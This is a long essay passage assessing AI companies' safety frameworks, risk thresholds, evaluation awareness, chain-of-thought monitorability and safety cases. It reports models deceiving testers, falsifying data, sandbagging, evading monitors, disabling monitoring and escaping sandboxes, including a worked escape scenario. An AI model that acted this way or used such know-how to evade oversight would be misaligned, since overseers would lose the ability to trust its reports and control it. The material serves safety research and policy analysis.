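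A company that copied the best existing text on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Much of the shortfall therefore exists because companies have not adopted what their competitors have already written.

The ranking is less reliable than the findings about gaps that all the companies share. Stelling and colleagues scored only the framework documents, so a careless company with a detailed document would outscore a careful company with a short one. They checked whether a company commits to having thresholds, but not whether the thresholds are set in the right place. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind about the same score as this one did (20%) but gave Meta only 5%, because it considered more than the framework text.

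No company states the risk it accepts as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI and xAI quantify the harm (for xAI, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage), but neither says what probability of such harm would make it stop.

### What would count as sufficient containment

In this evaluation, "containment" means the security controls that prevent people from stealing a model and the model from copying itself out. This is narrower than limiting everything a system can reach, but it covers the escape route people usually have in mind.

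The researchers scored companies separately on how precisely they describe their security measures and on whether they say what those measures must achieve. OpenAI got 40% on the first, the same as Anthropic. OpenAI's framework requires multi-factor authentication, encryption, staged attacks by testers and independent audits for High models. But OpenAI got 10% on the second, the lowest score of all. Its framework lists security measures without saying whether they would stop a skilled attacker.

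G42 scored highest on this criterion, at 90%. It says that for certain models it should be "highly unlikely" that any malicious person or organisation, including one with state backing, could obtain the weights. This is an improvement because it names an outcome and the adversaries, but it gives no probability, and "highly unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand. Google DeepMind scored 75%. It refers to security levels from the research organisation RAND, which rank protection by the strength of the attacker it should withstand, and explains why it matches each level to a capability. Google DeepMind was one of only two companies to score above zero for a quantitative containment threshold.

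For safeguards against misuse, the positions are reversed. OpenAI has the highest score, 75%, for describing what its safeguards should achieve, while no company scores above 10% for setting a measurable limit. Stelling and colleagues give the example that fewer than 1% of attempts to trick the model should succeed. If OpenAI had applied that limit to the refusal test alone, Astra's 8.5% would have exceeded it. A company could reasonably argue that the limit should apply to all the layers together, and it could then measure and publish the combined figure instead.

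### Thresholds for loss of control

The frameworks are weakest on the risk closest to takeover. Stelling and colleagues scored them on "assurance processes", their term for measures that would show a model is safe even if it is capable of causing harm and containment might fail. The median score was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 30%.

OpenAI comes closest to a measurable threshold in its self-improvement category. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (four weeks, in OpenAI's example), "sustainably for several months". If "several months" means at least three, about three generations would have gone by before the company could confirm that a model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI calls the faster progress a lagging indicator and the superhuman scientist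 a leading one, but it doesn't say how anyone would test whether a model is a superhuman scientist.

The framework puts other relevant abilities in a lower class, "Research Categories", which has no High or Critical thresholds. These include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, underperform on purpose in tests, and undermine its own safeguards. For models that are already High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI must argue that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, using one or more of five claims: the model cannot act autonomously, it has good values, it follows instructions reliably, overseers would catch it misbehaving, or its permissions prevent it from doing damage.

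A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. It covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and has three tiers for loss of control. At the highest tier, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and is so stealthy that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out" evasion of human control. Because ordinary monitoring might miss such a model, testers would have to instruct a model to hide its actions and see whether it succeeds, which only works if the model tries its best. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except for risks related to self-improvement.

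Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", including levels for instrumental reasoning, which it treats as a sign of possible misalignment. But the company calls these levels "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and sets no rule for how much risk is acceptable at each of them. It says it is researching what to do about models at the higher level, so it defines that threshold without specifying what must happen when a model reaches it.

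Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In version 2.2, from May 2025, the company described its ASL-2 measures in detail and its ASL-3 measures mostly as broad outcomes. It set no containment or misuse thresholds at ASL-4. Like the other two companies, it said it intended to develop assurance processes but did not explain how. Stelling and colleagues gave all three companies a score of 25% for this. Only Google DeepMind acknowledged that such processes depend on assumptions, for example about what a model is inclined to do, and it did not list those assumptions for any particular process.

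Anthropic's policy did better on timing, scoring 100% because it was the only one to require new tests both after a fixed interval and after a given increase in computing power. It also named an executive responsible for the policy, which most companies do not do.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Several frameworks let a company lower its standards if a competitor is less careful. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework had a looser clause, under which Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required if another company had already created the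 danger, because its own contribution "would be small". Meta's rule applies only when a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that matched a competitor's dangerous model might not trigger it.

This reasoning has some merit for misuse. If terrorists can already get the same help from a competitor's model, stricter refusals at OpenAI may protect very few people. The argument is much weaker for loss of control. A terrorist needs only one unguarded model, so a second adds little risk, but each misaligned model is a new source of danger. If two companies each ran a poorly guarded model with an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape would be almost 2%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should block this use of its clause if the company adds up the risk this way. A clause that covered only the company's own small contribution would not block it,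 and ten companies could each use the same excuse.

The requirement that OpenAI's safeguards stay ahead of the competitor's limits a race to the bottom. However, it ties the standard to the least careful developer, which may have no such clause. OpenAI may also find it hard to compare safeguards, since companies rarely publish how well theirs work.

### Rewriting a rule before it binds

Anthropic released version 3 of its policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), this version dropped the company's pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for this condition is that a careful developer that stops alone may give up its place to less careful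 ones. But when several companies are close together, none has a significant lead, so the condition would excuse all of them from pausing when competition is most intense.

xAI's rewriting of its framework is more suspicious. Stelling and colleagues point out that the draft contained specific capability thresholds and the final version of August 2025 did not. A month before the final version, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on cybersecurity tests. The researchers do not show that xAI removed the thresholds because of these results.

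OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks when it rewrote its Preparedness Framework in 2025. It argued that the problem needs solutions across society and does not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the need for a societal response doesn't excuse the company from responding too. The omission also matters for containment because, as Stix and colleagues warned, a sandboxed system might persuade people to give it more access.

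Some revisions strengthen a policy. The same rewrite made AI self-improvement a separate category, and OpenAI's changes during August 2026 mostly added requirements. OpenAI also published a list of its changes in 2025, which helps readers judge whether each one strengthens or weakens the policy. A revision is generally easier to trust if the company makes it before testing the model that the old text would have restricted.

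### A four-year deadline

Companies have also set goals with deadlines. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team that aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote at the time that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

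The goal was a better success criterion than most because it had a deadline and left the judgement to people outside the company. OpenAI said that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety communities with evidence and arguments, although it did not specify who had to be convinced or what share of them. The goal's main weakness was that it did not require OpenAI to slow the development of more capable models, or to do anything else, if the work fell behind. Outsiders also had no way to check whether the team was receiving its computing power.

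Anthropic's version 3 relies more on goals of this kind, in documents it calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps. Outsiders can check whether a company published something by the date it promised, but they would need an auditor with access to the company's systems to check whether it reached a promised level of security.

### Why companies want flexibility

The companies give several reasons for not committing to more, mainly that the science is young. OpenAI says that many of the safeguards it lists need further research, and it treats any single test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to elicit them. A limit written in 2023 might have been based on the wrong measure by 2026. In its September guidelines, OpenAI also said it would be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges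 at each level of capability. Strict rules also create problems for users, and OpenAI warns of interruptions to legitimate work.

Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while so much is uncertain, and that low scores may be natural for a young field. They also suggest that companies may avoid detailed commitments because these could create legal liability. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so a vague framework carries less risk of a fine. For OpenAI, that law applies to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Its risk-tier tables omit the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt development.

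The scientific argument is a good reason to keep changing the tests, but a much weaker reason to omit the level of risk that the company accepts. A company could state that it will not release a model if it estimates more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of severe harm per year, and still revise its estimation methods as often as it liked. Its estimates might be poor, especially at first, but everyone could see if it later raised the limit to 1 in 100.

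## Acceptable probabilities and what tests can show

Publishing a probability limit of 1 in 1,000 a year would be new for the AI industry, but nuclear and aviation regulators have used such limits for decades. AI companies can learn from those regulators how to choose a limit and how hard it is to show that a system meets one.

### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals for nuclear plants. For someone living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The latter was about 1 in 2,000 a year, so the goal is about 1 in 2 million a year. Nobody can measure such a small risk directly, so regulators also use targets for earlier stages of an accident, such as less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor per year. Engineers estimate that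 chance by listing the ways that pumps, valves and operators can fail and combining the failure rates.

For airliners, US and European regulators want to limit the probability of each type of failure that could destroy the aircraft to about one in a billion per flight hour. They started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million hours. Roughly a tenth of those accidents, or one per ten million hours, came from the aircraft's own systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure types and divided the one-in-ten-million rate by 100.

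Manufacturers don't fly a prototype for billions of hours to check this. Engineers test each system separately and calculate the chance that they fail together. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. This method works only if the failures are independent and the engineers haven't missed an important one. Nuclear history suggests some caution. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years and five had melted down, or about one per 3,000 reactor-years. That is about three times the American target of 1 in 10,000, though many of those reactors were outside the US and never subject to it.

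Aviation makes an exception for software, the part of an aircraft most like an AI system. Its main software standard, DO-178C, sets no failure rate, because software doesn't wear out at a measurable rate the way a pump does. Instead, the standard requires more rigorous development and checking as the consequences of an error get worse.

### Putting a number on takeover

The yearly probability of an AI takeover that kills everyone adds in full to each person's yearly risk of death. By the nuclear standard, the limit on that probability would be about 1 in 2 million a year. Regulators could reasonably want a lower limit, since nobody would be left to recover. Ord puts the natural extinction risk below 1 in 1,000 per century. If regulators allowed 0.1% of that risk, the limit would be below 1 in 100 million a year.

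A few proposals address AI specifically. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggest in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that companies state how much risk is too much, for example by limiting how far a model may raise the probability of a given amount of damage. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and relying mainly on the latter for decisions. They think regulators should ultimately set the acceptable risk. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a highly advanced AI. It is named after Arthur Compton, who reportedly would have stopped the atomic bomb project if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million.

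Researchers' published estimates of the danger vary widely. The table draws on Irving's *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Christiano's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* and Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

| Researcher | Event | Stated condition | Probability |
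|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None | About 50% |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | People build AI as fast and as easily as they can | About 50% |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans within a decade | None | Above 10% |
| Marcus Williams | AI kills all humans | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| David Dalrymple | AI causes human extinction | No further progress on alignment | 5–8%, down from 40–50% |

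These figures describe different events under different conditions, so averaging them would be meaningless. None comes from a count of past cases, and Irving says he is not claiming precision. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two writers who disclaim any special knowledge of AI, argues that people should examine the routes to catastrophe and the assumptions behind seemingly precise figures. A company that has to estimate its own risk has an incentive to arrive at a number just below the limit. In an exchange with Scientific American, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said that some level of safety is "good enough" but that the level depends on how the technology develops.

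These are good reasons to distrust the second digit of any estimate, but an error of that size is much smaller than the gap between the estimates and the nuclear limit. A 50% chance spread evenly over a century is about 0.7% a year, nearly 14,000 times the limit of 1 in 2 million. Dalrymple is among the more reassured researchers, and the bottom of his range would still be about 1,000 times the limit. Anyone who takes these estimates even roughly seriously has to either accept far more risk from AI than from nuclear power or conclude that developers are not close to an acceptable level.

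### The rule of three

Suppose a developer runs a model n times and it never fails. Let p be the true chance of failure in each run, and assume that the runs are independent. The chance of a clean record is then:

(1 − p)^n

To get a 95% upper bound, find the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives:

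p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in n runs can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, which is 1% after 300 runs. If the true rate were higher than that, 300 runs without a failure would be unlikely. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

| Claimed failure rate per run | Clean runs needed | Time on 100 machines, at one hour per run |
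|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

The yearly risk of a catastrophe depends on both the failure rate per task and the number of tasks. If agents carry out a billion tasks a year and any one of them could start a catastrophe, keeping the yearly risk below 1 in 1,000 requires a failure rate of about one in a trillion per task. Showing this by testing would take three trillion runs without a failure, equal to 3,000 years of ordinary use. Testing alone therefore can't show that a model meets the limits that nuclear and aviation regulators use, even if it behaves exactly the same during tests and afterwards.

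Assuming independence usually makes the risk look lower than the evidence justifies. Suppose the 300 runs are 30 repeats of each of ten scenarios, and the model does much the same thing in every repeat of a scenario. The developer then has about ten independent trials, and the upper bound is 26%. Three copies of a model that check each other's work are also less independent than two separately built hydraulic systems, because the copies share the same weights and may all have the same flaw.

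The tests also have to be representative of real use, because a clean result on one test may be a poor guide to the result on a similar one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a second model, acting as a safety reviewer, had just blocked one of Astra's actions. Astra never tried to get around the decision. In another test, the barrier was an ordinary warning or access error from the software Astra was using, and Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs. The rates for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were 5% on the first test and 64% on the second. The second test mostly involved low stakes.

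### When a model can tell it is being tested

In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests. The cars met the limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road, and more laboratory tests would not have exposed this. An AI model that recognises tests could cause the same problem even if nobody programmed it to. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test, evaluators cannot learn from those runs how it behaves at other times.

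Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were from tests. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. The human baseline was 92%.

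Recognising a test matters only if it changes behaviour, and there is evidence that it does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the researchers also found that awareness of being tested made covert actions less common, so the training was probably responsible for only part of the fall.

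Astra mentioned being evaluated more often in its written reasoning than earlier OpenAI models did. Apollo tested it for deception and sabotage in six simulated environments and found such mentions in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. The figure for GPT-5.5 at the high setting was 27.7%. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs.

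By the rule of three, zero in 20,000 would support a rate below 0.015%. Apollo did not claim this. It believes the low rates are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment or misalignment, because the model recognised so many tests and the testing lasted only three days. Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast essay on slowing AI development, reports that "the testers" told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe. That is a stronger claim than Apollo's, which concerned only its own results. But she is right that a rule that stops development until a model passes a safety test is only as good as the test.

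If a developer discards every run in which the model mentions being tested, an awareness rate of 50.6% reduces 300 clean runs to about 148 and raises the upper bound from 1% to 2%. That increase is modest, but the calculation assumes that the model always writes down when it notices a test. If it sometimes notices without mentioning it, the true bound could be far higher.

OpenAI tried to make its tests harder to recognise by reconstructing real work. It took 54,218 past tasks from employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and kept each conversation up to the last step. Astra and Sol then each produced a new last step using simulated tools. Another model compared the simulated and real versions and mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%.

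Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system, and Sol received 73. The difference remained after OpenAI removed the cases where either model mentioned a test. This is better evidence than an artificial puzzle can provide. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating material, so some of the difference could come from misbehaviour that OpenAI missed.

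A model's awareness that it may be in a test also makes bad results hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated setting where the internet appeared to be reachable by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The model often considered whether the setting was simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the results are much weaker evidence of real danger. But AISI points out that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before attacking real systems.

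### How well monitors can read a model

Researchers eventually exposed Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. AI models can similarly be monitored in real use, but the value of doing so depends on monitorability, or how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour. If a monitor catches a fraction d of failures and detects none in n runs, the record supports an upper bound of about 3/(d × n) on the failure rate. No bound can be calculated if d is unknown. With 300 runs, the bound is 1.1% if the monitor catches 90% of failures, and 10% if it catches only 10% of them.

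The chain of thought is often the most informative thing a monitor can read. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that a 2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors called this monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI tests it in three ways. In the first, researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and ask a monitor whether the change influenced the answer. In the second, they give the model problems with few possible solutions and ask the monitor which steps the model took. In the third, the monitor predicts something researchers can check, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

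OpenAI's score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor flags by the share of good cases it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 90% of bad cases and leaves alone 80% of good ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

OpenAI compared monitors that saw only a model's reasoning, only its actions, or everything. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol from reasoning alone at most reasoning lengths, mainly because it writes shorter reasoning that often omits what the monitor needs. The gap narrowed when the reasoning was longer. Astra was also generally harder to monitor when the monitor saw everything. It was easier to monitor from actions alone, but in one environment this was because it hid its misbehaviour less well.

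A related test measures whether a model can control its chain of thought on request. Researchers take an ordinary exam question and add an instruction, such as to write the reasoning all in lowercase. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. Low scores are better, because a model that can't follow harmless instructions about its reasoning probably can't disguise that reasoning either. AISI's tests suggest that the tasks Astra can do without written reasoning may be about ten times longer than before. OpenAI has no plans to offer a mode with the reasoning turned off.

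OpenAI then told the models to carry out sabotage in a copy of its own systems and hide it. Astra was substantially better than Sol at evading monitors that read only the reasoning. A sensitive monitor with access to everything caught nearly all the sabotage, but OpenAI's production system sometimes failed to give the sabotage the highest alert level. Astra could also deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

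These results mostly show what Astra can do when told to evade a monitor, and are much weaker evidence of what it is inclined to do. However, OpenAI reports some cases in which knowing about the monitor was enough for Astra to try to evade it. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause the model's increased control over its reasoning. The LessWrong commentary *GPT-6 Astra* doubts the company's similar claim about the overall loss of monitorability.

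OpenAI's case for releasing Astra anyway relies on alignment tests in which the model broke restrictions less often than Sol. But developers need monitoring partly because models can recognise alignment tests. When the evidence from tests and the evidence from monitoring both get weaker in the same model, neither can fully make up for the other.

### Answers that may come too late

Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI, thinks this kind of uncertainty will persist. He doesn't expect people to resolve several of the most basic disagreements about AI safety until it is too late to change course. He concludes that they have to act despite the uncertainty, and that the time to pause AI development is now. According to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, a summary of his interview with the organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving thinks the companies' alignment plans might work. But all the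 evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important respects, and nothing compelling shows that the plans will work on superhuman ones. He thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, though it could also take 10 to 20.

A million clean runs of today's models are not a sample of what a superhuman model would do, because the population changes between the test and the event. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* similarly argues that nobody knows where the critical thresholds are, and that AI could get out of control quietly inside a laboratory with no earlier warning.

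The main reply is that developers don't move from today's models to superintelligence in one step. Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that safeguards can evolve gradually alongside the models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, goes further, arguing that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because progress has been smooth and no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Researchers can also run small trials with "model organisms", which are real models studied in toy settings that bring out misalignment. Because success and failure can be measured in these settings, the trials could help to estimate d, the share of failures that a monitor catches.

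Combining several kinds of evidence helps too. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, a safe model always passes a type of test, and a dangerous one passes 40% of the time. One pass lowers the probability of danger from 50% to 29%, and five passes lower it to 1% if the tests are independent. But suppose three quarters of the dangerous model's passes happen because it recognises tests in general. It then has at least a 30% chance of passing every test, so the probability of danger never falls below 0.3/1.3, or 23%, however many tests the model passes. Evidence that fails for a different reason, such as measurements of the model's internal activity, could lower the probability further.

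Small trials are most useful if later failures resemble earlier ones. Breakthrough Journal compares alarming test results to those from test flights of prototype aircraft, which pilots push to extremes to see what breaks. The comparison is fair for an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, after which OpenAI built new tests and tightened its controls. But a model, unlike an aircraft, can learn from how testers respond to its failures. Christiano warns that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, in which case each round of fixes could make the remaining failures harder to find.

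The reply shows that people can learn a good deal before superintelligence arrives, but not that they can learn enough in time. Irving himself wants much broader theoretical and empirical research. A fall from 50% to 23%, or even to 1%, would be real progress but would still leave the risk thousands of times above what a nuclear regulator would accept. Irving's argument also creates a difficulty for the pause he recommends, because if people can't resolve the basic disagreements until it is too late, a pause that lasts until everyone agrees would never end. Governments would have to accept something weaker than full agreement, just as they would have to accept something weaker than the strict proof of safety that Barnett discusses.

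## Safety cases and proofs of safety

Test results can't show that a system is safe unless someone explains why its good behaviour in tests should continue afterwards. A safety case sets out that explanation in writing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a report that uses evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and engineers now also write them for military aircraft, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Anthropic published some sketches of safety cases for AI in 2024 and expects that a full one could run to hundreds of pages.

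### From the top claim to the evidence

A safety case starts with a top claim about the whole system and a description of the setting in which the claim should hold. The writers divide the top claim into sub-claims, and divide those further until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result or an inspection record. At every level, an argument explains why the sub-claims or evidence below are enough to establish the claim above. Many engineers draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses different shapes for claims, arguments and evidence.

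People often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the safety claim. For example, they might present as evidence that a model failed to escape in 60 staged attempts. The argument would need to include the claim that those attempts were at least as hard to resist as anything the model will try in training, which is much easier to dispute than the test result. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI framework for basing the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly on evidence, without an argument.

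### A small safety case for a training run

The developer in the earlier example plans a training run of about two months. The top claim is that this run will not cause serious harm outside its environment, which is the developer's registered machines. Serious harm means any injury, damage of over $1 million, or a break-in at another organisation. The claim covers at most 90 days, and the developer accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is false. These figures are invented.

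To do serious harm directly, the model would have to make a serious attempt to get out, escape from the sandbox, and do the damage before anyone stopped it. The chance of harm by this route is therefore:

P(attempt) × P(escape, given an attempt) × P(not stopped in time, given an escape)

| Sub-claim | Highest chance that it fails | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model makes no serious attempt to get out | 1 in 10 | Reviews of the training tasks; behaviour tests on saved versions | The model recognised the tests |
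| If it tries, the sandbox holds | 1 in 20 | 60 staged attempts by the strongest available model, none successful | The attacking model held back, or the new model becomes more capable than the attacker |
| If it gets out, staff stop it in time (**bears the most weight**) | 1 in 10 | Staged escapes with measured detection and response times | The flaw that lets the model out also disables the monitor, or the harm is faster than the response |
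| No other route leads to serious harm | 1 in 2,000 | A search for other routes by people outside the team | Someone finds a route that is not on the list |

The sandbox figure comes from the rule of three, since 3/60 is 1 in 20. Multiplying the first three figures gives 1 in 2,000. Adding the allowance for other routes brings the total to 1 in 1,000, which just meets the limit.

The claim about stopping the model matters most because its evidence comes from escapes that the testers designed. In a real escape, the model would have found a flaw that nobody knew about, and the same flaw might let it switch off the monitor or alter the logs. If that happened in half of all escapes, the chance of harm by the direct route would be at least 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/2, or 1 in 400. The safety case would then fail even though every test result was accurate.

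Speed is the other problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system raising a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or else they should pause the activity. The safety case would therefore also have to argue that an escaped model could not do serious harm in an hour. That would be hard to argue for a model like Astra, which can break out of a hardened web browser.

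The figure for the sandbox also assumes one serious attempt. If the model made ten, each with an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, the chance of at least one escape would be about 40%. Training runs use many copies of a model at once, so the developer has to say how many attempts the safety case allows for.

### OpenAI's guidelines as a specification

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The guidelines say developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. They call full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the documentation may fall short of a full safety case for now. The guidelines do not cover deployment, as The Indian Express notes.

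The documentation has to cover three technical subjects:

- **Alignment training.** Staff and AI agents review the training tasks and repair those that reward cheating. The developer tests the model's alignment, tracks whether it recognises tests, and sets thresholds that block the run. Automated graders must not see the model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its reasoning.
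- **Containment.** The developer secures both the sandbox and the machines that host it. It uses versions of the model saved during training to attack them, along with every service the model could touch, such as a stored copy of web pages. It keeps the agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** The monitoring system must catch a high share of known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically.

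*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by the journalist 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the review process. Someone from another team looks for holes in the safety case, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report. The training team must respond to it. The case then goes to the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. The senior staff responsible for the run also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

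A safety case can become invalid after approval, so the company must have a plan to pause every affected run at once if someone discovers a problem that might undermine the case, such as a security flaw. Internal overseers can read the case, and auditors must have enough access to check it. After a serious incident, the company has to investigate the cause and publish its findings. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, another Chinese report, adds that developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for example to grade or train other models. Such reuse is one of the "other routes" in the worked example that a developer could easily miss.

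These rules state precisely who must do what, but the technical standards include few numbers. The guidelines call for blocking thresholds on test recognition without giving values, and for a monitor with high recall without saying what share of misbehaviour it must catch. Without that share, nobody can calculate a limit on the failure rate from a clean monitoring record. The guidelines also require a deadline for answering alerts but don't say how long it should be, although OpenAI had published its 30-minute targets in August. They don't specify how many failed escape attempts are enough, or what overall chance of harm is acceptable.

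The vetoes partly make up for this. Suppose the three reviewers agree that a run has a 1 in 500 chance of causing serious harm, and the highest risks they would accept are 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The second and third would veto the run. In effect, the company's limit is that of its most cautious reviewer. But that limit can change whenever the company replaces a reviewer, and all three work for the company that wants the model.

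thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff, so that the power does not sit at one level of management. He would also count an attempt by the model as an incident even if something stopped it. He thinks that following all the guidelines would be a large improvement, but that it still would not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. In particular, he worries about listing the risks one by one, since the list may be incomplete.

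OpenAI has since brought in outsiders. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations whose assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six working inside the company for four months. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
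2. Strong tests and staged attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

The claim about detectability seems to matter most, because if monitors can't detect the reasoning behind subversion, seeing no attempts in tests or internal use is much weaker evidence that none took place. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Assessors get access to what each evaluation needs, which thezvi points out is less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

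### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have not adopted most of the method. AI researchers often justify using safety cases by citing their record in nuclear power and aviation, but that record gives them little support unless they also adopt the techniques used there.

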